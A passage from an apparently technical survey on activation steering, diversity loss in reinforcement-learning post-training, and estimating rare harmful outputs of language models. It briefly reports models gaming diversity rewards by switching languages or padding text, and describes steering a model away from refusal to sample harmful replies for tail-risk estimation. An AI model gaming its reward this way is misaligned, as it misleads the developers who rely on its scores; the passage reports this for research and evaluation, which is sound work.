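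Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢⱼ) νⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼνⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢμᵢ = m_T − m_S.

The second equality holds because the columns of any coupling add up to the target shares. The third holds because cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, average to the mean of the whole set.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose 80% of the source is at 0 and 20% at 10, while half the target is at 4 and half at 12. The means are 2 and 8, so the difference of means is 6.

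| Coupling | Displacement of the large cluster | Displacement of the small cluster | Average weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Independent | 8 | −2 | 6 |

If a hidden state x has routing weights wᵢ(x) that add up to 1, CHaRS pushes it by d(x) = Σ wᵢ(x)Dᵢ. Subtracting the identity gives

d(x) − (m_T − m_S) = Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ) Dᵢ.

A clustered map can therefore differ from the difference of means only where the routing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

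In the released CHaRS code for toxicity, they hardly differ. The code fits four clusters to averages of whole comments. These averages lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is about equally far from all four centres. Makarov measured the average push in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and found that it was within 0.7% to 2.7% of the difference of means.

Makarov then ran Abdullaev and colleagues' code at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT on 3,000 toxic prompts. The comparison used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. The margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. CHaRS was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and both measures. When Makarov steered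 a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical text for about half of the prompts.

Makarov's runs also did not show the advantage over Linear-AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues reported for CHaRS on Gemma2-2B. Makarov did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, the models on which Abdullaev and colleagues found larger advantages. CHaRS matched the difference of means, with one exception. When Makarov fitted both methods to the last token of each comment, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the difference of means on Granite at strength 3.

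### A clustered map that does differ

Makarov used the identity to design a map that can behave differently. He fitted 32 clusters to individual tokens, used a much sharper coupling, and narrowed the routing so that each token follows mainly its nearest clusters. The control, a second map built from the same clusters and coupling, pushes every token by almost the same vector. That vector is not the difference of means, because the control's routing ignores cluster sizes.

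The table shows how much toxicity each map left, compared with the difference of means at the same strength.

| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Token-level map with narrow routing | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Nearly constant map | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

Across three random seeds for the clustering, the token-level map at strength 3 left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite. At that strength, the difference of means had itself removed 85% of the original toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. Among 3,000 continuations, the number that the classifier rated as probably toxic fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

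At equal strength, the token-level map produces less fluent text than the difference of means, with 17% higher perplexity on Granite. But the difference of means needs a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much toxicity on Granite. When the two methods remove the same amount of toxicity, the token-level map's perplexity is 12.5% lower on Granite and 7.2% lower on Gemma. Strong steering with any of these maps also reduces fluency on harmless prompts, where strength 3 raised perplexity by 23–37%.

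The main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, which could bias its scores in the maps' favour. Two classifiers trained on other data also showed the advantage on Granite. On Gemma, only one of the two showed it, and only at strength 3.

It is unclear where the gain comes from. Part of it may come from a better single direction, since the nearly constant map shifts all tokens in almost the same way and still left 14–30% less toxicity than the difference of means. The token-level map beat the nearly constant one on Granite but not on Gemma. The two maps also differ in the width of the routing and the use of cluster sizes, so the Granite result doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently. Makarov did not test a single vector equal to the token-level map's average push, or a simpler way of pairing the clusters. On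 a different task, Abdullaev and colleagues found that transport beat nearest-neighbour pairing by only about one percentage point when each used its best number of clusters.

### When a blurred coupling destroys the text

The CHaRS code sets the smoothing ε equal to the median ground cost. With the default routing, this does no visible harm because the coupling hardly affects the push. When Makarov used the same ε in the token-level map, the text at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from about 0.9 to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite. Setting ε to a tenth or a hundredth of the median did not cause this collapse.

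In a real model, the collapse may happen because a blurred coupling pushes tokens from every cluster towards a common average, which removes differences that later layers may need. In the one-dimensional example, the independent coupling sends both clusters to the same point, 8, so it moves the small cluster by −2, against the overall direction of change. Makarov measured a much larger sideways push under the blurred coupling but did not test whether this push caused the collapse.

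The automatic scores were not a reliable way to detect the damage. At strength 2 on Granite, the map with the blurred coupling left 36% less toxicity than the map with the sharp one, because broken text contains fewer insults. On Gemma, perplexity improved from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 while the text got worse, because a loop of short words is easy to predict.

### Steering compressed models

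Companies often compress a model's parameters to 8 or 4 bits each before deploying it, which shifts its activations. Makarov found that after compression, the token-level map still left less toxicity than the difference of means, by 29–46% on Gemma and 56–60% on Granite. Maps fitted on the original models also worked on the 4-bit versions without refitting. Any extra toxicity was at most 14% of what the difference of means leaves.

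Compression to 4 bits made the unsteered Granite model 12% more toxic, so developers should measure toxicity again after compressing a model. All of Makarov's results come from two small models, one behaviour and continuations of at most 50 tokens.

### ResOT for hallucinated objects

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes describe objects that are not there. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResOT, a method for reducing these hallucinations. Earlier methods delete the components of the hidden states associated with hallucination. ResOT moves those components instead, because they can also carry useful information.

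Zhao and colleagues ran each model on 5,000 images, each with one faithful and one hallucinated description, and recorded the hidden states at the end of each description. They took the main directions of variation in the hallucinated states and removed the part that lies in the main directions of the faithful states. Within the small subspace that remained, they fitted a Gaussian to each set of states and computed the optimal map between the two. During generation, the more closely a hidden state resembles the hallucinated set, the further ResOT moves it along this map.

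| Model | Captions with a hallucinated object, before | After ResOT |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% | 29.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 56.8% | 30.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.2% | 39.8% |

GPT-4o also rated all three models' descriptions as more accurate after ResOT. Its detail ratings rose slightly for two models but fell from 6.09 to 5.81 for LLaVA-1.5, so some of that model's improvement may come from less detailed descriptions.

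In further tests on LLaVA-1.5, deleting the components in the chosen subspace left 37.8% of captions with a hallucinated object, shifting only the mean left 32.0%, and applying the full Gaussian map left 29.2%. Shifting the mean therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over deletion, and matching the covariance accounts for the rest. Applying the Gaussian map in a random subspace instead left 51.6%, no better than an unsteered model, so the choice of subspace matters more than the choice of map.

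### Steering with a Schrödinger bridge

In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compute a direction for each hidden state from the sample activations around it. Their method, COBRAS, starts from a Schrödinger bridge, which is the random process closest in KL divergence to undirected random motion among those that carry the undesired activations to the desired ones. Hidden states at a given layer have nearly equal lengths, so COBRAS treats them as points on a sphere and restores each vector's length after moving it.

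With finitely many samples, the problem reduces to an entropic coupling between undesired and desired samples, with half the squared distance along the sphere as the ground cost. COBRAS uses this coupling to weight the samples, then moves each hidden state in small steps towards nearby desired samples and away from nearby undesired ones. A gate weakens the steering, or turns it off, when a prompt is unlike the data used to build the map.

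Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on TruthfulQA with free-form answers. They measured the percentage of answers that were true, the percentage that were informative, and a score that combines the two.

| Model | True | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 32.1 → 45.5 | 96.5 → 93.4 | 29.1 → 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.7 → 85.2 | 94.8 → 80.3 | 36.9 → 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 82.8 | 97.6 → 84.9 | 43.0 → 68.1 |
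| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 → 83.3 | 86.4 → 86.0 | 64.8 → 69.7 |

COBRAS had the highest combined score of the eight steering methods compared on every model, but its lead on Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B was half a point or less. In separate tests, it reduced toxicity by 41–54%, and its answers were judged more helpful than the unsteered model's in 52–60% of comparisons. Its standard form slowed generation by 32%.

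Several older methods improved truthfulness but lost accuracy on mathematics or general knowledge, while COBRAS stayed close to the unsteered models. The gate explains much of this difference. When Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to three other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, those methods also kept nearly all their accuracy on the two tests. However, if an unfamiliar prompt leads the model to behave badly, the gate will probably leave that behaviour unchanged.

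The mathematical analysis links the steering direction to the ratio of desired to undesired density, but only in a limiting case with a fixed kernel width and vanishing transport costs. It does not prove that the practical method is optimal.

### From activations to outputs

A map moves activations towards whatever target its developers fit it to, good or bad. Even a perfect match between the steered and target activations at one layer would not guarantee the intended output distribution, because later layers combine the hidden states of many tokens and the output depends on the joint distribution of those states. As in the example of the two coordinates, the hidden states of two tokens can each have exactly the right distribution but occur together in combinations that never appear in the target texts.

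In practice, the match is not perfect either. The difference of means matches only the average. ResOT's map matches the mean and covariance, and Zhao and colleagues note that this aligns the full distributions only if both are Gaussian. The maps are also estimated from finished texts, but steering acts mostly on text the model is still writing. In Makarov's experiments, about three-quarters of the steered positions were in the model's own continuation.

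Distance between activations is also a poor measure of change in meaning. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the model writes "not" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10h₁)), ignoring h₂. Moving h₁ from 0.1 to −0.1 has a squared distance of 0.04 and lowers the probability of "not" from 73% to 27%. Moving h₂ by 5 has a squared distance of 25 and leaves the probability unchanged. Minimizing squared distance therefore penalizes the second move over 600 times as much as the first, even though only the first can reverse a sentence's meaning.

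As with the polite support assistant, matching distributions also leaves open which old output becomes which new one.

Makarov's comparison of individual prompts shows that one method can produce less toxicity than another on average and still produce more on some prompts. At strength 2, the token-level map left 16% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. Its toxicity score was lower by more than 0.05 on 5.9% of Gemma's prompts and 10.2% of Granite's, but higher by more than 0.05 on 4.5% and 7.0%. To find the prompts that got worse, a developer has to generate answers with and without the map and compare them prompt by prompt.

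## Checking whether diversity survived

An exponential tilt with a weak penalty can rule out good answers by design, but training can also lose answers that the target distribution includes. A mode is a distinct kind of answer with a noticeable share of the probability, and losing one is called mode dropping. It can result from the update rule, chance in sampling, or the model having to produce its outputs with a smooth map.

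### Updates that favour common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, analyse a model with one adjustable number per answer, its logit. The probability p_i of answer i is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, with no penalty, each logit changes at the rate p_i a_i, where a_i is the answer's reward minus the current average. The ratio of two answers therefore changes at the rate

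d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Because of the factor p_i, a common answer gets a stronger push than a rare one with the same reward. Suppose in the headache example the three acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and the overdose advice gets 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the pushes are 0.060 for the painkiller answer, 0.028 for water and 0.002 for the hospital warning. Solving the equations numerically until only 0.1% of answers recommend an overdose gives probabilities of about 0.92 for the painkiller, 0.08 for water and 0.003 for the warning. The filter described earlier removes the overdose advice just as well but leaves 0.667, 0.311 and 0.022.

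When acceptable answers have equal rewards, every mixture of them has the same average reward, so the objective does not favour collapse. The collapse comes from taking plain gradient steps on logits. A KL penalty also changes where training ends up, because the optimum under the penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in blaming the objective and calling collapse inevitable even with a KL penalty. Their analysis applies best to training with little or no penalty, which is now common for mathematics and code.

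Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. In the idealized model, training then stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so each acceptable headache answer gets a probability of one third, as with MARA. In practice, the method modifies GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified version estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the group, with a floor on the estimate to prevent extreme rewards. If a group of 16 contains 15 painkiller answers and one water answer, and the floor is 0.2, each painkiller answer receives a reward of 1.07 and the water answer receives 5.

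Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid solutions. They measured the percentage of those solutions that the model found within a fixed number of samples. FlowRL is another method designed to preserve diversity.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
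| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, 43.9% was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. The worst, with groups of four, was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO, and results did not rise steadily with group size. In a separate drug-molecule test, the method found 7,371 high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for a standard algorithm.

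Another of their experiments used a small grid world where two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. The paths to an outcome are like paraphrases of the same answer. GRPO ended up producing almost only the outcome with 35 paths. Inverse scaling kept both because it counts outcomes, not paths. To do the same for advice in plain language, a developer would need a program that recognizes when two replies give the same advice.

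### Chance losses in small groups

The random drift described earlier can remove a mode even when the update rule favours none. This drift is hard to avoid in small groups. If two kinds of answer are equally likely, a group of eight contains four of each only 27% of the time.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated training with 300 possible answers. Two modes earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0. When the modes started with equal probability, their probabilities diverged, generally faster with smaller groups of sampled answers. Another 900 simulations varied the group size (8, 16 or 32), the strength of the KL penalty (two levels) and the size of one of the modes. In 92.4% of these runs, a mode became so unlikely within 1,000 steps that a group contained less than one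 example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those modes recovered during the next 200 updates. The target distribution included both modes in every run, so the losses came from training.

Recovery is rare because a mode that is missing from a group earns no reward there, and its probability falls as the correct answers that are present gain probability. A mode that makes up 2% of the model's answers is missing from 85% of groups of eight. Inverse scaling can't help in those groups because it raises the rewards only of answers the model has just given.

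Li and colleagues therefore store answers before training begins. They draw 128 answers to each problem from the base model and keep a varied selection of the correct ones. During training, they replay a stored answer only when it has become less likely than it was under the base model. On six mathematics tests, a model with half a billion parameters trained this way solved 46.9% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 45.4% after ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy on a single attempt was essentially the same (24.9% against 24.8%). The store can miss rare answers. If a kind of answer makes up one in 1,000 of the base model's answers to a problem, there is an 88% chance that none of the 128 samples will include it.

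DMPO, the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, has the same limit. For each group of G answers, it sets target shares proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how strongly reward counts, and adds the squared difference between the target shares and the model's own shares to the GRPO loss. If the average squared difference in a group is below δ, each answer's share is at least its target share minus √(Gδ). This guarantee doesn't cover answers outside the group.

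It is also weaker than it looks, because DMPO computes the model's shares from the average log-probability per token. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens have equal rewards, but the model is 22,000 times as likely to write one as the other. Their averages differ by only 0.1, so DMPO assigns them shares of 0.525 and 0.475, which leaves almost nothing to correct.

DMPO improved results on hard optimization problems such as finding short routes. On problems given as text, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. On problems given as images, it scored 43.1%, against 38.4% for GRPO. It also gained 2.0% on mathematics. These scores measure how good the solutions are, so they don't show how many different ones the model can still find.

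### Smooth maps and separate clusters

There is a different obstacle for one-step image generators, such as those that RWTD aligns. They map noise to images continuously, and a continuous map must stretch space sharply to split one cluster into two. The Lipschitz constant L of a map is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove how large L must be. Suppose the noise follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the target is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters with shares λ and 1 − λ. Each cluster has standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. Any map that produces this target exactly satisfies

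L ≥ σ exp( D²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2 ),

where Φ⁻¹(λ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share λ of the probability below it. The proof uses the fact that any surface dividing the noise into two halves must pass through a region where the noise is fairly dense. The map can thin out the probability along that surface by a factor of at most L, so unless L is large, too many outputs land between the clusters.

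With σ = 1 and equally probable clusters, L must be at least 7.4 at a distance of 4, 90 at a distance of 6, and about 3,000 at a distance of 8. The bound is lower when the clusters have unequal probabilities. If one cluster has 2% of the probability, the bound at a distance of 6 is 11.

If the gap between the clusters contains no probability, no map with a finite L can produce the target exactly. Let d be the width of the gap and λ the share of the larger cluster. The total variation between the output and the target is at least Φ(d/(2L) + Φ⁻¹(λ)) − λ, where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a point. For d = 6 and L = 10, this bound is 0.118 when the clusters are equal and 0.011 when the smaller one has 2% of the probability. A generator that drops the 2% cluster has a total variation of 0.02, so keeping the cluster could reduce the total variation by at most 0.009.

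The theorem covers generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and most normalizing flows, and developers often limit L in these networks to keep training stable. Diffusion models, which build an image in many small steps, reproduced separate modes in experiments by Salmona and colleagues with a relatively small Lipschitz constant in the trained network.

Activation steering has a similar problem when it has to map one source cluster onto two target clusters. A linear map such as Linear-AcT's can't split a cluster, and any other continuous map has to be steep somewhere. Sampled text largely avoids the problem because the sampler makes a discrete choice. If "yes" and "no" each have probability 0.5, a random number just below 0.5 gives "yes" and one just above it gives "no". The network only has to output the two probabilities, so the theorem does little to explain why chatbots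 lose variety.

### Which training stage loses diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity at 13 points in the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with seven billion parameters. It sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

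| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity while learning from example answers, and its diversity changed little after that. Those answers came from only two other models. The examples for Instruct came from more sources, and more of its loss came during DPO. This suggests that the training data matter as much as the method, but the two models are not independent, because the developers trained Instruct starting from the fine-tuned Think model. RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less capable, solving 50–61% of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

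Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Diversity did not recover, and accuracy fell by up to 32% on verifiable tasks.

Two measures of diversity on story prompts moved in opposite directions after Think training. The variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the stories became more similar even though their wording varied more.

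### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Diversity also falls when a model simply stops making mistakes. Huang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula. Let ρ be the share of correct answers, H₊ the entropy among correct answers and H₋ the entropy among wrong ones. The total entropy is

H = h(ρ) + ρ H₊ + (1 − ρ) H₋,

where h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). In their experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊, since there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose H₊ is 2, H₋ is 6, and accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Total entropy falls from 4.69 to 2.73, a drop of 42%, even if the distribution of correct answers is exactly the same as before.

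Karouzos and colleagues made a similar comparison using embedding distances. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming test and less than 10% for another.

Huang and colleagues use the same separation to design a penalty. An ordinary KL penalty also penalizes the shift from wrong answers to right ones that training is meant to produce. Their conditional KL penalty compares only the distributions of correct answers under the new model and the reference model. The filter in the headache example would incur no penalty, because it multiplies the probabilities of all three acceptable answers by the same factor. In practice, the algorithm computes how much log-probability each correct answer in a group has gained and penalizes only the difference between that gain and the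 group's average gain.

Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics problems with the conditional KL penalty, kept about as much variety in its correct answers as it did with an ordinary KL penalty, and it reached higher accuracy. Training without any penalty gave the best results on problems similar to the training data, but performance deteriorated severely on a much harder set. Like other methods that learn from groups of sampled answers, conditional KL can correct only for answers that appear in the group.

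### Whose perspectives become hard to elicit

A narrower set of answers matters less if users can still get the missing ones by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one individualist and one collectivist. They trained copies of several models to favour one side of six such value differences, then asked new questions with and without instructions to take a particular side.

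Before training, Llama-3.1 followed instructions to take either side on 88% of the questions. After three passes through the one-sided examples, it did so on only 0.9%, and it chose the trained side by default on essentially all questions. Its ability to recognize which answer expressed which side fell from 76% to 11%, so most failures were not refusals.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, its compliance with instructions to argue for the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Multiple-choice tests can therefore exaggerate how completely a perspective has disappeared.

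The perspective disfavoured in the training data became hard to elicit, even when a sizeable minority of the preferences supported it. After reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, the model produced the favoured side by default on 93% of questions when 25% of the preferences supported the other side, and on 92% when the preferences were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it did so on 70%.

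Dierking and colleagues also trained on survey questions that divide American demographic groups. Before this training, the model already gave the majority position of very liberal Democrats on political questions 82% of the time. Training it towards either that group or very conservative Republicans reduced the share of questions on which it could follow both groups from 46% to 31%. These experiments isolate the effect of one-sided training. They do not describe any deployed product, because training for those products mixes many objectives.

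Part of the loss was easy to reverse. After a short round of training on recognizing the two sides, Llama-3.1 again followed either instruction on 95% of the value questions, though it still chose the trained side by default on 90%. A model's default answer is therefore partly separate from the range of answers it can give.

Developers can change the default itself by setting a target share for each perspective and penalizing the model for missing it. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best share of each perspective is then proportional to (its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α, where α depends on the strength of the penalties. If RLHF leaves a perspective with 0.1% and its target is 50%, α = 0.5 raises it to only about 3%. In their two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved the shares closer to their targets.

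### A test procedure

No single diversity score can show which kinds of answer remain. A developer can find out by counting them:

1. Before looking at the new model's answers, list the kinds that matter for each prompt, with a category for anything else. Treat paraphrases as one kind. Include what the reference model says and what experts think it should say.
2. Write down a target share for each kind and the lowest share that would be acceptable.
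3. Sample both models with the settings that users will get. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind at least once, draw about 3 divided by its share, which means 59 answers for a share of 5% and 149 for 2%. Sixteen answers would miss a 2% kind 72% of the time.
4. Label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If a language model does the labelling, check a sample by hand.
5. Report every share next to its target, the number of kinds above their minimum (coverage), the entropy of the shares, and the average embedding distance. If a kind never appears in n answers, its true share could still be as high as about 3/n.
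6. Repeat the comparison using only acceptable answers, then ask explicitly for each kind that has become rare.
7. Repeat the test on other training runs, since chance may determine which kind disappears.

An invented example shows why the report should include coverage. For a headache prompt, the target probabilities are 0.80 for the painkiller answer, 0.15 for water and 0.05 for the hospital warning. The embedding distance is 0.1 between two versions of the same advice and 0.5 between different kinds of advice. Neither of the two trained models ever gives the warning.

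| Measure | Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, water, hospital | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.85, 0.15, 0 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.234 | 0.300 | 0.202 |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Total variation from target | 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Kinds covered | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Model A looks more diverse than the target by embedding distance and entropy because it splits its answers evenly between the two common kinds. Model B looks close to the target in total variation because the missing kind is rare. Only the shares and the coverage count show the loss. Measuring behaviours much rarer than 1% requires other methods, since ordinary sampling would take thousands of answers per prompt.

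Diversity scores are also easy to game during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes models that raised their scores by switching languages or adding unnecessary text. Its method, MoDA, rewards diversity only in answers that meet a quality threshold. It measures each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour so that one odd answer can't raise the whole group's score. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original model gave 18. MoDA achieves this by giving the model a different role number in each prompt, so a test of ordinary use would leave out the role numbers.

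### When less diversity is better

A question with one correct answer, such as when Einstein was born, doesn't need varied answers, and *Forty Shades of Blue* keeps an ordinary mode for such prompts. On one programming test, less than 10% of the lost diversity came from correct answers, so training mostly removed programs that did not work.

For creative writing, the answer depends on whether one considers a single user or all users. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge model chose the trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A person who wants one story is better off with the trained model, but a teacher whose thirty students all used it may find that their stories have much the same plot.

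Variety also helps people who can compare several attempts. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers were nearly identical. On questions about common misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate, because the models' most common answer was often the popular mistake.

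## Checking rare but important behaviours

Counting answers by kind works well for kinds that make up a few percent of answers, but some behaviours matter even when they are much rarer. Training must preserve the good ones, such as the hospital warning, the refusal of a truly dangerous request, and a competent answer to someone who writes in a minority dialect. Harmful ones, such as the overdose advice, must stay absent once training has removed them.

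### The price of dropping a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with the hospital warning 2% of the time and with ordinary advice otherwise. The ground cost is 1 for replacing the warning with ordinary advice and 0.03 for rewording an answer without changing its advice. One new model never gives the warning. Another gives the warning and the ordinary advice in the same proportions as the reference model, but words every answer in a way the reference model never did.

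| New model | Total variation | KL(new‖reference) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives the warning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rewords every answer | 1 | infinite | 0.03 |

The model that lost the warning is closer to the reference under all three measures. With the ground cost of 3 from the earlier headache example, dropping the warning would have a higher transport cost than rewording, but dropping a behaviour with a share below 1% would again have a lower one.

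Suppose training removes a behaviour that makes up a share s of answers and spreads its probability over the other answers in proportion to their original probabilities. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is s, the KL divergence is −log(1 − s), which is close to s when s is small, and the Wasserstein distance is at most s times the largest ground cost. If the behaviour appears in one answer in 10,000, the total variation distance and KL divergence are both about 0.0001.

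Reversing the order of the KL divergence makes it infinite when a behaviour disappears completely, but it can still be small when the behaviour almost disappears. If the warning falls from 2% of answers to one in 50,000, the reversed KL is 0.118. If a behaviour starts at one answer in 10,000, the same thousandfold fall gives a reversed KL of only 0.0006.

### What a clean sample shows

The earlier test procedure used the rule that a behaviour absent from n answers could still have a rate as high as about 3/n. This is because a behaviour with probability r is absent from n independent answers with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 answers, none of them harmful. If one is harmful, the upper limit rises to 1.6 in 100,000.

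The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the labels are correct. Even a low failure rate can mean many failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages per day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean over 25,000 failures a day.

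Small samples can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its single most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

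Some of these increases may come from errors by the automatic judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If 10,000 answers were sampled for each request and all were harmless, the judge would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. A developer who tests for very rare failures needs to read the flagged answers.

### Estimating rarer events

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a second model that misbehaves more often. Write p(x) for the tested model's probability of an answer x, q(x) for the second model's, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, 1 if harmful and 0 otherwise. With k samples from the second model, the estimated rate is

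(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, the second model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the second model as under the first. Of 500 samples from the second model, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Drawing 500 samples from the first model would probably have produced no harmful answers.

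Angell and colleagues built the second model by steering the tested model's activations away from refusal. They then mixed its probabilities with the original model's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, to keep the weights from varying too much. They estimated rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

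These estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which cannot confirm rates far below one in 10,000, and some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². If the second model almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not reveal the problem. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

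The rate of a behaviour under one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the tested model. They pause generation at intervals, group similar unfinished answers, and give each group about the same number of continuations. If a rare group seems likely to lead to the harmful behaviour, they make extra copies of its answers and give each copy a smaller weight, so the group's total weight does not change. They estimate the probability of the harmful behaviour by adding up the weights of the finished harmful answers. This estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but poor grouping makes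 it very noisy.

The method was tested on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The average estimates from the two best settings were within 1% and 4% of this rate. But individual estimates varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than the rate, even though each run used 14,336 samples. The reference rate was also uncertain, since it came from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, so it would still need a very large sample to estimate this rate reliably.

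The samples from Liu and colleagues' method remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When they widened the definition in a second example, the method at its best settings estimated the new rate to within about 2% from the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method, which had targeted its sampling at the old definition, gave an estimate less than half the true rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for estimating how often rare answers occur and studying what they look like.

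### Rare inputs and forecasts

A harmful behaviour can also be rare because few inputs cause it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random inputs make a given token a model's top choice, when the true rate is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs worked best. The paper also tests an extrapolation method that splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so 65,536 recordings give over four billion combinations. This method did better than ordinary sampling.

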